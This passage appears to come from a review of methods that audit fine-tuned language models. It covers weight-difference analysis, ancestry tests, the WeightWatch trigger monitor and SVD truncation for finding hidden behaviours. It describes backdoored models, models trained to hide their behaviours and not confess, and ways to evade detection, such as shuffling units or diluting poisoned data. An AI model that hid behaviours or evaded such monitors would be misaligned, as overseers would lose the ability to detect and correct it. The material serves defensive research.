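Horwitz and colleagues guessed licences from siblings, and also estimated test scores for the Mistral-7B family. Only about 300 of the family's approximately 17,500 models had a score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They estimated a model's score by averaging the scores of its five nearest scored relatives, counting steps along the arrows in either direction. The estimates were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a naive guess, and had a correlation of 0.885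 with the true scores.

The estimates may be worse for the other 17,200 models, since people who publish test scores may not be typical uploaders.

### Testing whether two models share ancestry

A monitor often only needs to check whether a suspect model descends from the base named on its label. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test, with the null hypothesis that the two models started from independent random weights.

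The test relies on the fact that a layer's hidden units, the intermediate values it computes, have no natural order. Shuffling them, along with the weights attached to them, leaves the model's output unchanged. Under standard training methods, training is also just as likely to produce a shuffled model as the original. So the test makes 99 shuffled copies of the first model and checks whether the original is closer to the second model than every copy is. For independent models, this happens 1% of the time. For a base and its fine-tune, it should happen practically every time, because unit 7 in one still corresponds to unit 7 in the other.

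A faster version pairs up the most similar units of the two models and measures how well the pairing preserves the units' order. Combining the results from all layers can give extremely small p-values. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. In their Llama 2 results, the related models had p-values around $10^{-308}$, the smallest the software could represent, and the independent models all had p-values above 0.1. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

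With a gap that wide, a monitor can set a very strict threshold and expect almost no false positives, provided nobody has tampered with the weights. An uploader can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Shuffling would also ruin the subtraction of the base weights from the fine-tuned weights, because their rows would no longer line up.

Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test for models with a common kind of layer in which every hidden unit has two sets of input weights. Shuffling one set without the other should break the model. The test matches the hidden units of two models separately for each set of weights, then checks whether the two matchings agree. It still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained any one of a model's 32 layers of this kind from scratch. The test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on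 141 independent pairs of models were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as a valid test's should be.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, get around shuffling with algebra. If $W_{\text{in}}$ leads into the hidden units and $W_{\text{out}}$ leads out of them, a shuffle $P$ turns these into $PW_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}P^{T}$. Their product doesn't change:

$$W_{\text{out}}P^{T}PW_{\text{in}}=W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}.$$

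Even independently trained models share part of this product, a multiple of the identity matrix, so Thakur and Khoury remove that part and compare the rest. Their score separated descendants from unrelated models perfectly (an AUC of 1), but the benchmarks were small, and one had only 45 pairs of 30-million-parameter language models. The score also correctly distinguished three relatives of Llama 2 from seven unrelated models. On undisguised models, comparing the weights directly worked just as well.

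*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compares how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer. Across more than 110 pairs of models, this method distinguished three groups: pairs that share a base, pairs of different-sized models from one developer's series, and unrelated pairs. Earlier weight-based methods often confused the last two. Telling them apart helps with tracing a developer, but less with studying weight differences, because a 3-billion-parameter model can't be subtracted directly from a 7-billion-parameter one.

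Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, identify a model's parent using only model outputs. They give the suspect model and a candidate parent the same few thousand prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. They also compare the suspect in this way with a set of control models that are not its ancestors. The candidate is identified as a parent only if it agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does, after a correction for multiple tests. On more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the parents identified were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the true parents.

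The results depend heavily on the controls. With only four random controls on the more varied of two benchmarks, fewer than 10% of the named parents were correct. Increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 on that benchmark raised the share of true parents found from 56% to 77%, but slightly lowered the share of named parents that were correct, from 95% to 92%, because the test began to pick up similarities unrelated to ancestry. Zhu and colleagues found a similar weakness in output comparisons. Code Llama's outputs differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than some independently trained models' outputs did. When the weights are public, testing them is better.

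Neither Zhu and colleagues' tests nor Thakur and Khoury's score can distinguish a parent from a sibling. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) try to infer which model descends from which by comparing what each has learned. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and its children inherit much of that increase. A child should therefore assign higher probability than its parent does to examples from exactly one task, the one it trained on last, and higher probability than its grandparent does to examples from two.

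The researchers' main method correctly identified 74% of parent models when they had the actual training examples, and 56% when they used similar examples that the models had not seen. Guessing would identify about 17% on most of the trees. The method also requires a list of every task used in the model family, which a monitor rarely has.

Ogawa and colleagues linked the same models by weight distance and recovered every link in all 25 trees, but not which model in each link was the parent. An analyst who knows the original base model can work that out, because every link must lead away from the base. Those trees were small and had no missing models, whereas many of the models listed as parents are no longer on Hugging Face.

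### Merges, quantised copies and changed vocabularies

Even with a known ancestor, subtraction may not isolate one person's training. Most merging methods take a weighted combination of several fine-tunes of one base, so the difference is

$$W_{\text{merge}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(W_i-W_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the weight given to parent $i$. If one parent has a backdoor and a weight of 0.3, its part of the difference shrinks to 30% of its original size and sits among the other parents' changes.

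The same equation lets an analyst recover the mixture. Bin Adil and Aamir search for the mixing weights that best reproduce the merged model from a list of candidate parents. For Monarch-7B, whose maker published weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. An analyst could then subtract that mixture and examine whatever remains. But the candidate list has to be complete. When it lacked the true parent of another model, AlphaMonarch-7B, the fit gave a weight of 0.44 to a grandparent. Some merging methods also delete part of each parent's changes at random, which leaves noise about as large as the changes.

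Quantisation rounds every weight to one of a small number of values, so the difference between a quantised fine-tune and its base contains rounding errors as well as the changes made by training. The parent is still easy to find. When half the models in a test had 8-bit weights, MoTHer's accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point.

Reading the difference is harder, because rounding to 4 bits can change a model about three times as much as a light fine-tune does. Bin Adil and Aamir report that a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine of 0.998 with the original. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine of $c$, their difference is $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ times as long as either, so the rounding errors amount to about 6% of the size of the weights. The same formula gives 2% for Nous-Hermes, a light fine-tune. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can't reliably tell rounding from light fine-tuning at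 that precision.

The training may still be visible if its changes are concentrated in a few directions. Rounding errors that behave like independent random numbers spread over all 4,096 directions of a typical matrix, and the strongest direction has only about 1/32 of the total size of the noise. Suppose a rank-16 adapter makes a change one third as large as the noise, divided evenly among its 16 directions. Each direction then has 1/12 of the total size of the noise, well above the 1/32 in the strongest noise direction. A full fine-tune that made an equally large change, but spread it over thousands of directions, would be hidden by the noise. An analyst who can find the unquantised version should use that instead.

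Adding tokens to the vocabulary changes the shape of only the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to token scores. If a fine-tuner adds two tokens to a 32,000-token vocabulary, each of these matrices gains two rows, and the analyst can subtract just the rows that both models share. If the order of the tokens changed too, the analyst has to match the rows by token. Adding layers is more disruptive. SOLAR-10.7B's makers expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for the expanded model.

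### Choosing what to subtract

Suppose someone trains a base model $B$ on medical questions to make $P$, and someone else then trains $P$ further to add a backdoor, making $F$. For one two-by-two matrix, let the two changes be

$$P-B=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad F-P=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.8\\0&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The medical training has strength 5 and moves the output along $(0.6, 0.8)$. The backdoor has strength 1 and moves it along $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Subtracting the original base gives both:

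$$F-B=\begin{pmatrix}3&-0.8\\4&0.6\end{pmatrix}=5\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+1\begin{pmatrix}-0.8\\0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The medical change accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the squared size of $F-B$, so an analyst who reads only the strongest direction of that difference will conclude that $F$ is a medical model. $F-P$ contains only the backdoor.

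If the first person had instead planted the backdoor and the second had added the medical training, $F-B$ would be the same matrix, but $F-P$ would contain only the medical training. Subtracting the immediate parent therefore misses any changes inherited from that parent, while subtracting the original base can leave small changes hard to find among large ones.

Subtracting a sibling $S$ by mistake is worse than either, because the sibling's training then appears with its sign reversed: $F-S=(F-B)-(S-B)$. If the sibling learned to write French, $F$ will look as if someone had trained it to stop writing French. MoTHer's error with Stable Diffusion 1.4 would have had this effect. Related base models can cause a similar problem. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool ranked the correct parent first for all 13 public models in its main test and falsely matched none of the candidates from other families. But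 it can return a tie between Mistral-7B versions 0.1 and 0.3, so an analyst could still subtract the wrong one.

An analyst who has every ancestor can avoid choosing among them by subtracting each model from the next, starting from the original base. If one ancestor is missing, one of the differences will combine two people's changes.

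## Reading the main directions of a weight difference

An analyst who has the right base model can subtract its weights from the fine-tune's and break each matrix of the difference into singular directions, ordered by strength. Zhong and Raghunathan built a monitor called WeightWatch, based on the idea that the strongest directions correspond to behaviours that fine-tuning added. It computes the directions once, from the weights. While the fine-tune runs, it measures how far the model's activations point along each direction and flags any input that produces an unusual value.

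### How WeightWatch works

In each layer, only the attention block's output matrix and the MLP's "down" matrix write to the residual stream. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the MLP processes each token separately. For each of these matrices, WeightWatch subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tune's and keeps the 20 strongest output directions of the difference. A model with 32 layers therefore has $32 \times 40 = 1{,}280$ directions.

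Each piece $\sigma_i u_i v_i^T$ of the difference moves the layer's output along $u_i$ whenever the input pattern $v_i$ is present. If fine-tuning taught a layer to respond to a trigger, a prompt with the trigger should push the residual stream unusually far along one of the $u_i$. WeightWatch measures this by the cosine between the direction and the activation $a$ that leaves the layer:

$$\cos(a,u_i)=\frac{a\cdot u_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert u_i\rVert}.$$

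Both unusually high and unusually low values count, because the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary. Flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the piece unchanged.

To set a baseline, the monitor runs the fine-tune on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine that each direction reaches on any token. It then flags a later prompt if even one token falls outside any direction's range by more than 0.01, a margin that allows for numerical error. For example, if a direction's range is −0.12 to 0.15, a token that scores 0.31 triggers a flag, but one that scores 0.155 does not. Zhong and Raghunathan keep separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, and they leave out the last three layers, which caused numerical problems.

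After flagging a prompt, the monitor widens the range to include the new value. A second prompt with the same trigger could then pass, so the published detection rates apply to the first use of a trigger. An operator who confirms an attack would have to keep the attack's value from widening the range.

One of the test models shows why it helps to take the directions from weights. It complies with harmful requests that contain the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". Zhong and Raghunathan first looked for the main directions of variation in the model's activations. These directions separated triggered from untriggered prompts when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10. A direction from the weight difference, computed without any triggered prompts, separated the two groups cleanly, even though it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

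### How many false alarms to expect

Any ordinary conversation may set a record by chance. Take one direction and $n$ ordinary conversations in random order. Each is equally likely to have the highest cosine, so the chance that the latest one does is $1/n$. The chance that it has the lowest is also $1/n$, which makes the false positive rate for one direction $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the chance that at least one of them gives a false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances:

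$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{2t}{n}.$$

For 1,280 directions the bound is $2{,}560/n$. It falls to 1% after 256,000 conversations.

The observed rates were much lower. For the backdoor tests, Zhong and Raghunathan set the ranges using about 45,000 conversations and measured false positives on the next 5,000. The average rates were between 0.20% and 0.70%, compared with a bound of 5.7% at that point. A typical rate of 0.56% is roughly $250/n$, a tenth of the bound, and would fall to 1% after 25,000 conversations if it followed that formula. In a longer run on Llama 3.1 8B, the rate also fell in proportion to $1/n$.

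The bound is loose, probably because it adds up the directions' false alarms as if each occurred on a different conversation. One odd conversation, such as one in a rare language, is likely to break the records for many directions at once. The margin of 0.01 also prevents false alarms when a record is broken only narrowly.

The argument assumes that later traffic resembles earlier traffic. On 1,000 prompts from a different collection of real chats, the false positive rate reached 1.3% for one model. The bound would also hold for 1,280 random directions, so it is no reason to expect the monitor to catch anything. Detection depends on whether the directions from the weights are related to the backdoor.

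### Results on backdoored models

Zhong and Raghunathan tested versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They trained the full fine-tunes themselves, but other researchers had made most of the models, using either LoRA or reinforcement learning with poisoned human feedback. The table's prompts column gives the share of triggered requests that the monitor flagged before the model wrote anything, and the completions column gives the share flagged by the end of the answer.

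| Training | Trigger | Prompts | Completions | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | Discussion of OpenAI | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
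| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | One string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

In eight of the nine setups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of completions. The exception is the LoRA model with three alternative triggers, "BadMagic", "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan think the last two were so common in the ordinary conversations that the normal ranges already covered the model's reaction to them. They trained a replacement with the triggers "BadMagic", "DeadSecret" and "RichDuck", none of which an ordinary user would type. The share of prompts flagged rose from 27% to 53%, but the share of completions rose only from 67% to 70%. Common words therefore explain at most part of the weakness. The replacement model was also somewhat incoherent, which may have affected the result.

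The 93% detection rate for full fine-tunes with two alternative triggers is less worrying, because every miss came from a checkpoint at step 100 or 200, before the backdoors matured at around step 250. The rate is an average over 15 checkpoints, saved at intervals during the training of three models. The monitor missed no checkpoints from step 300 onwards.

Full fine-tuning gave worse results with an earlier set of models, trained on a smaller and messier public dataset. For the three kinds of trigger, 99%, 56% and 73% of those models' completions were flagged. Zhong and Raghunathan then generated cleaner training data, which produced more coherent models and the figures in the table. Preferring coherent models was reasonable, but a monitor can't control how carefully an attacker prepares the data. The new dataset was also unusually favourable to detection because about half of its 1,252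 examples contained the trigger. An attacker could mix a few hundred such examples into a large ordinary fine-tune, and the backdoor might then not be among the 20 strongest directions of any matrix.

Zhong and Raghunathan compared WeightWatch with two other detectors on the five models trained by reinforcement learning. One of them, BEAT, needs only a model's outputs. It attaches the incoming text to a harmful request and checks whether the model stops refusing, as it would if the text contained a trigger. The other detector runs both the base model and the fine-tune and flags inputs on which their activations are far apart.

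| Model | WeightWatch, under 2% false positives | Size of activation difference, 2% | BEAT, 2% | BEAT, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 98.7% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 63.6% |
| trojan2 | 100% | 96.5% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| trojan3 | 100% | 11.5% | 32.0% | 97.8% |
| trojan4 | 100% | 51.8% | 2.9% | 26.8% |
| trojan5 | 100% | 19.8% | 8.0% | 43.5% |

The BEAT paper reported better results, but it measured false positives on 100 short, clean prompts. The conversations here included jailbreak attempts and instructions such as "summarise the passage above". When an instruction like that is attached to a harmful request, the model writes a harmless summary instead of refusing, and BEAT wrongly flags the instruction as a trigger. Real traffic contains plenty of such text, so the harder test seems fair.

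The size of the activation difference does badly because it combines all the effects of fine-tuning. These models had learned to refuse harmful requests as well as to obey the trigger, and in some of them the refusal training moved the activations further than the trigger training did. WeightWatch measures each direction separately, so a large change along one needn't hide a change along another.

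Subtracting the base model's weights also mattered. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights directly, they still caught every triggered prompt on two of the five models, but on trojan1 they caught 6.7%, with a false positive rate of 9.7%, which is worse than flagging prompts at random.

### Detecting questions about unlearned topics

A backdoor string is easy to detect in one way, because nothing in ordinary conversation resembles it. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested WeightWatch on three models trained with unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge of a topic. For these models, the monitor has to detect a whole subject rather than a specific string.

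For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, the method flagged 91% of completions to questions about the books. For Circuit Breaker, a Llama 3 model trained to produce nonsense instead of harmful content, the figure was 95%. For Zephyr-RMU, whose developers had removed hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, it was 36%. The false positive rate was at most 1.8%.

These tests made the monitor's task somewhat easier. The researchers knew what each model had unlearned, so they were able to remove the relevant conversations from the text used to set the normal ranges. Someone who downloads an unfamiliar fine-tune doesn't know which conversations to remove.

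They also tried the reverse, leaving everything in and looking at which conversations produced the most extreme cosines. For the Harry Potter model, 1.8% of these conversations contained the words "Harry Potter". For five other models, the share was 0.1% or less. An analyst who read through them could probably work out the topic without guessing it beforehand. The signal for Zephyr-RMU was weaker, with "virus" appearing in 0.6% of its extreme conversations, compared with 0.2% to 0.4% for the other models.

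### An audit of OLMo, Qwen and Llama

Zhong and Raghunathan then used this approach on the instruction-tuned versions of three popular models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose fine-tuning nobody had tampered with. They ran each model on the same million conversations. For every direction, they took ten of the conversations with the highest cosines and ten with the lowest, and cut each off at the token that produced the extreme value. They then had GPT-5.1 describe in at most ten words what each set had in common, and counted keywords in the descriptions.

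| Subject of the description | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 16 | 61 | 67 |
| Maths or formulas | 15 | 23 | 64 |
| Steps | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Emoji | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Politics | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Each model had over a thousand descriptions, so even the larger counts are a small share. Many descriptions, such as "Multilingual chats; highlighted pieces are word endings or punctuation/garbling," are of little use to an auditor. Some of these directions may have a real function that no ten-word summary can capture, and others may mix several functions. At one end of one Llama direction, two of the ten conversations were about Chinese political doctrine, including the one furthest toward that end, and the rest were about topics such as programming and Japanese grammar. The short description mentioned only that the sentences broke off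 in the middle. Llama's count of zero for politics is therefore partly due to the summarising.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the models' behaviour, and the results supported two of the findings. They gave each model 30 competition maths problems without asking it to reason step by step. The word "first" appeared in 77% of Qwen's answers and 70% of Llama's, but only 30% of OLMo's, which matches the order of the two groups in the table. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen's higher rate is consistent with its 26 emoji directions, but OLMo used emoji four times as often as Llama despite having fewer emoji directions, so small differences in the number of directions probably mean nothing.

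The tests compared the three fine-tunes with each other, not with their base models, so Qwen's tendency to use emoji may have come from its base model rather than from fine-tuning.

OLMo allows a more direct check because its developers published the training data. Zhong and Raghunathan took samples of 3,000 examples from it and had a language model classify them by topic. Midjourney prompts made up only 0.13% of the example answers used for fine-tuning, yet three directions were about them. Marketing made up 5.8% of the same data and had two directions, politics made up 3.7% and had none, and maths made up 7.7% and had 15.

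Zhong and Raghunathan's explanation is that training on a topic doesn't always change behaviour. OLMo scored only 8.5% on a test of school maths despite being trained on many maths examples, while a Llama model of similar size scored 80.6%. Their explanation is plausible for maths. For politics and marketing, other explanations are also possible. The base model may already have been able to write such text, so that fine-tuning had little to change, or the ten-word summaries may have lost the topic. On any of these explanations, the number of directions is a poor guide to what was in the training data, and an auditor can't treat a missing direction as evidence that a topic was absent.

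### Behaviours that the text doesn't activate

The directions come from the weights alone, but interpreting one requires text that activates it. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their audit can't find a backdoor if no conversation contains the trigger. A million ordinary conversations almost certainly don't include the code phrase that triggers Goel and colleagues' basketball fine-tune. The backdoor's direction may be on the list, but the conversations with the most extreme activations along it would be about something else.

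The live monitor, by contrast, works best when the trigger is missing from the text used to set the normal ranges, but it can't raise an alarm until someone uses the trigger. The monitor is useful to a company that runs a downloaded fine-tune for its customers, because the company sees every prompt. It is much less useful to a repository such as Hugging Face, whose users mostly download models and run them elsewhere.

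*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) both note that scoring directions against the vocabulary, unlike WeightWatch, needs no conversations.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also point out that directions taken only from the matrices that write to the residual stream can't show changes made elsewhere. If fine-tuning adjusts only the matrices that read from the stream, the weight difference for those that write to it is zero, and there is nothing to decompose. This can happen without any intent to hide changes, because people often attach LoRA adapters only to the query and value matrices of the attention block, both of which read from the stream.

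A direction may also reflect the training prompts, regardless of what the model learned to do with them. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each of their backdoored models, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but only normal answers. When they searched the changes in the reading matrices for the trigger, it stood out as clearly in the controls as in the backdoored models. They know of no earlier test of these methods against such controls. WeightWatch's near-perfect detection rates may therefore partly measure how well it recognises a string that was frequent in training. A flagged string would still be worth investigating, but the flag wouldn't prove that the string changes the model's behaviour.

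*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted WeightWatch's decomposition to give each fine-tune a single score without using any text. The score separated harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.57 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. The size of the weight difference did better, at 0.64 to 0.74. On backdoored models, the decomposition score had an AUC of 0.46. These results suggest that the directions need text, or some other aid, to be informative. They don't contradict the detection rates for live monitoring, because the adapters changed only query and value matrices, which WeightWatch normally ignores, and the task was to judge whole models instead of individual prompts.

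### Keeping only the strongest direction

One such aid is the fine-tune itself. In 2026 a group of researchers proposed deleting most of the weight difference and asking what remains about its own behaviour. They call the method SVD rank truncation and describe it in a post, *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, and a conference paper, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*. In every matrix they replace the full difference with its strongest piece:

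$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{T}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sigma_1\,u_1v_1^{T}.$$

They add this to the base model and question the result.

Their test models come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from chat transcripts demonstrating it. All were then trained not to confess when asked. Truncation is meant to remove the effect of this later training and keep the behaviour.

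The researchers had noticed that a single piece dominated most of the matrices they examined. They measured this by the stable rank,

$$\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

which is 1 if there is only one piece and 16 if there are 16 equally strong ones. Most of the matrices came out between 1 and 2, so the strongest piece made up at least half of the squared size of the difference. They guessed that it held the hidden behaviour and that weaker pieces held the training against confession.

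The truncated version of each model answered 15 questions inviting it to admit to unusual habits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses at the behaviour, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The experiment was run nine times. One of the models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. Its full version answered that it sometimes hedges too much, while the truncated version answered that it might be overly agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations.

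With truncation, success rates were 85% to 98% for models trained on documents and 18% to 38% for models trained on transcripts. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, an automated investigator that could only chat with the models succeeded 35.5% of the time overall. With the best additional tool, which has the model continue many pieces of raw text, it succeeded 58% of the time overall, and 87% and 83% on the two groups of document-trained models. The gain from truncation on document-trained models is therefore modest. Some of it may come from the investigator, since Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than GPT-5. In the truncation experiments, a method that compares the two models' output probabilities and doesn't look at weights also matched truncation's performance.

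The gap between document-trained and transcript-trained models probably arose because the transcript-trained models had not learned to describe their behaviour as well. Before the training against confession, they admitted it 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the document-trained models, so they would rarely confess even if truncation removed that training perfectly. They also had higher stable ranks, so their behaviour may have been spread over several pieces. Truncation did worst on behaviours that appear only in particular contexts, which suggests it may work poorly for finding backdoors.

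Sheshadri and colleagues' procedure may suit the method especially well. They trained one adapter for the behaviour, froze it, trained a separate adapter against confession, and added the two. The adapters' effects might be harder to separate if both were trained at the same time. Nobody has verified that the strongest piece holds the behaviour, and the researchers call the idea speculative. They also haven't tested truncation on full fine-tunes.

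They tried it on a model trained to exploit 52 biases in the scoring systems used in AI training. One bias rewards needless decimals, as in "15.0 push-ups". With one piece per matrix, GPT-5 identified none of the biases. With two or three pieces, it identified three of a possible ten, since it had only ten guesses. This model's stable ranks were much higher, as one would expect of a model that had to learn so many separate habits.

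A fine-tune with an innocent main purpose would be even harder. In the two-by-two example of a medical model with a backdoor, the medical training had strength 5 and the backdoor strength 1. Keeping only the strongest piece of that difference would preserve the medical training and delete the backdoor, even though the stable rank of $26/25=1.04$ makes the difference look ideal for truncation.

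## Reading a weight difference as words

An analyst can score a weight difference against the vocabulary to get a list of related words. This doesn't require any conversations, so it could in principle expose a backdoor before anyone uses the trigger. Matrices that write to the residual stream can show which words a fine-tune has become more likely to produce, and matrices that read from it can show which words the fine-tune has learned to react to.

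A simpler plan would be to give the raw numbers to a capable language model. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network. Without using any tools, GPT-6 Astra identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. Language models are harder to read. In another experiment, an LLM had to use the weights of two fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, to pick the one trained to be sycophantic. It failed in four attempts.

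*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes a pilot on the same base model in which the LLM could also write its own analysis code. Given one backdoored and one clean fine-tune, it picked the backdoored one in 17 of 17 pairs. Judging one model at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models. It often found the changed output but didn't call it a backdoor because it hadn't found the trigger. Judging one model at a time is the more realistic test, since an analyst rarely has a clean version of the same fine-tune. Bulut therefore had a fixed script do the arithmetic and told the LLM what the fine-tune was supposed to do.

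### From the weights to a page of tokens

Bulut imagines a team that orders a fine-tune from a supplier and writes a brief of a few sentences. In the main test, the team asks for better code for web requests and says that the model should not change where requests go. The main backdoor changes where they go when a prompt contains a phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial". The generated code then contacts a host whose name ends in ".invalid" instead of ".test". Nobody can register either kind of name, so the experiment is safe. With a real domain, the attacker could collect whatever the code sent.

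The script summarises each weight difference on one page, in two tables of 40 rows. The first table uses an approach similar to WeightWatch's. For every matrix that writes to the residual stream, the script takes the 16 strongest output directions. It also takes the changes to 32 individual units of each MLP, which brings the total to 2,304 directions, and scores them all against the 262,144 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. The table lists tokens that strongly match at least one direction but seldom do so in reference fine-tunes. On the page for one backdoored model, the top token was "invalid", which was among the ten best matches for 20 directions and did not qualify for the list in any of 30 reference fine-tunes. This shows that training changed the model's output of "invalid", but because the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, it doesn't show whether the word became more likely.

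The strongest directions also leave out most of the change. In three full fine-tunes that Bulut examined, the top 16 directions accounted for only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change to the MLP's output matrix in the median layer. The second table therefore uses the whole change to one component, the MLP of the last layer, and tests it on a limited set of inputs.

Those inputs are the 115 different tokens in the correct answers to six example tasks. One of them is "test", which ends every host name in the tasks. The script takes the vector $e$ for "test", puts it through the last MLP with each model's weights, and subtracts:

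$$d=\text{MLP}_{\text{fine-tune}}(e)-\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(e).$$

Only a normalisation step and the unembedding matrix come after this MLP, so the script can score $d$ directly against every token. It then converts each score into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the token exceeds the average token. For the backdoored fine-tune, row 41 of the page lists the five highest:

| Token | z-score |
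|---|---|
| "invalid" | 9.0 |
| " invalid" (with a leading space) | 6.8 |
| " Invalid" (with a leading space) | 6.6 |
| "Invalid" | 6.3 |
| " INVALID" (with a leading space) | 4.6 |

For a random direction, the highest z-score in the vocabulary is about 4.7. Gemma uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores, so $e$ also roughly represents the model's state when it is about to write "test". Row 41 therefore means that where the base model would finish a host name with "test", the fine-tune pushes towards "invalid". This is approximate because the real state depends on the rest of the text.

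None of the 22 reference fine-tunes for this table had "invalid" among its top five tokens at that point. The page also shows how many standard deviations the top token's z-score is from its average in the reference fine-tunes. For row 41 the distance is 9.9, which is within the range of 5.8 to 14.2 that Bulut found for the top rows when comparing each reference fine-tune with the others in the same way. An analyst therefore has to know what "test" and "invalid" would mean in a host name to recognise the backdoor, because the size of this number isn't enough to identify it. Most rows resemble row 42, where a comma raises "<=" and other bits of code.

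GPT-6 Astra then receives the brief, the six tasks and the page, but has no access to the model itself. It lists up to three findings and gives a score from 0 to 100 for the probability that the fine-tune does something security-relevant outside the brief. A score above 50 counts as a flag. For this page, it listed the change from ".test" to ".invalid" in the host and gave a score of 93. When the brief allowed the change to ".invalid", it listed the same finding but gave a score of 5.

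### How many backdoors the LLM found

Bulut fixed the prompt, the threshold and the criteria for success before building the test set. The LLM flagged 40 of the 47 full fine-tunes that had learned the main backdoor, and it described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean fine-tunes, a false positive rate of 2.2%. That rate would be more of a problem for someone screening a whole repository than for a team checking a single delivery. Most of the false alarms involved unrelated words, such as "root" or "list", that seemed to replace part of a path or host name.

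Detection was worse when the backdoor made up less of the training data. The LLM caught 15 of 16 backdoors when 22% of the training examples were poisoned and 11 of 16 when 4% were. Bulut did not test lower rates. The word "invalid" appeared on six of the seven pages that the LLM passed, usually in only one or two relevant rows.

Bulut also tested whether the verdicts depended on the evidence. The LLM flagged none of the 47 pages when the rows that revealed the backdoor were removed, but 41 when the same number of other rows were removed. It flagged 1 when the brief permitted the redirect, and 42 when the brief permitted a redirect to a different domain. The LLM was evidently comparing particular rows with the brief, not reacting to a general oddness in the pages of backdoored models.

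In another check, Bulut trained 640 clean fine-tunes whose answers contained ".invalid" as often as a backdoored model's did, but only because the tasks asked for it. The LLM flagged five of them. This is a good result but a less impressive one, because the LLM hardly ever had to decide what "invalid" meant. Across these and 96 more fine-tunes of the same kind, only 2 of 736 pages listed the word. The base model could already write ".invalid" on request, so the training probably had little to change. By contrast, the trigger still stood out in the reading matrices of Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls.

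Bulut had designed the page around the main redirect, and other backdoors were harder to find:

| Backdoor | Fine-tunes flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to ".invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another host | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host name changed | 0 of 12 |
| Two harmful changes proposed by another LLM | 2 of 16 |

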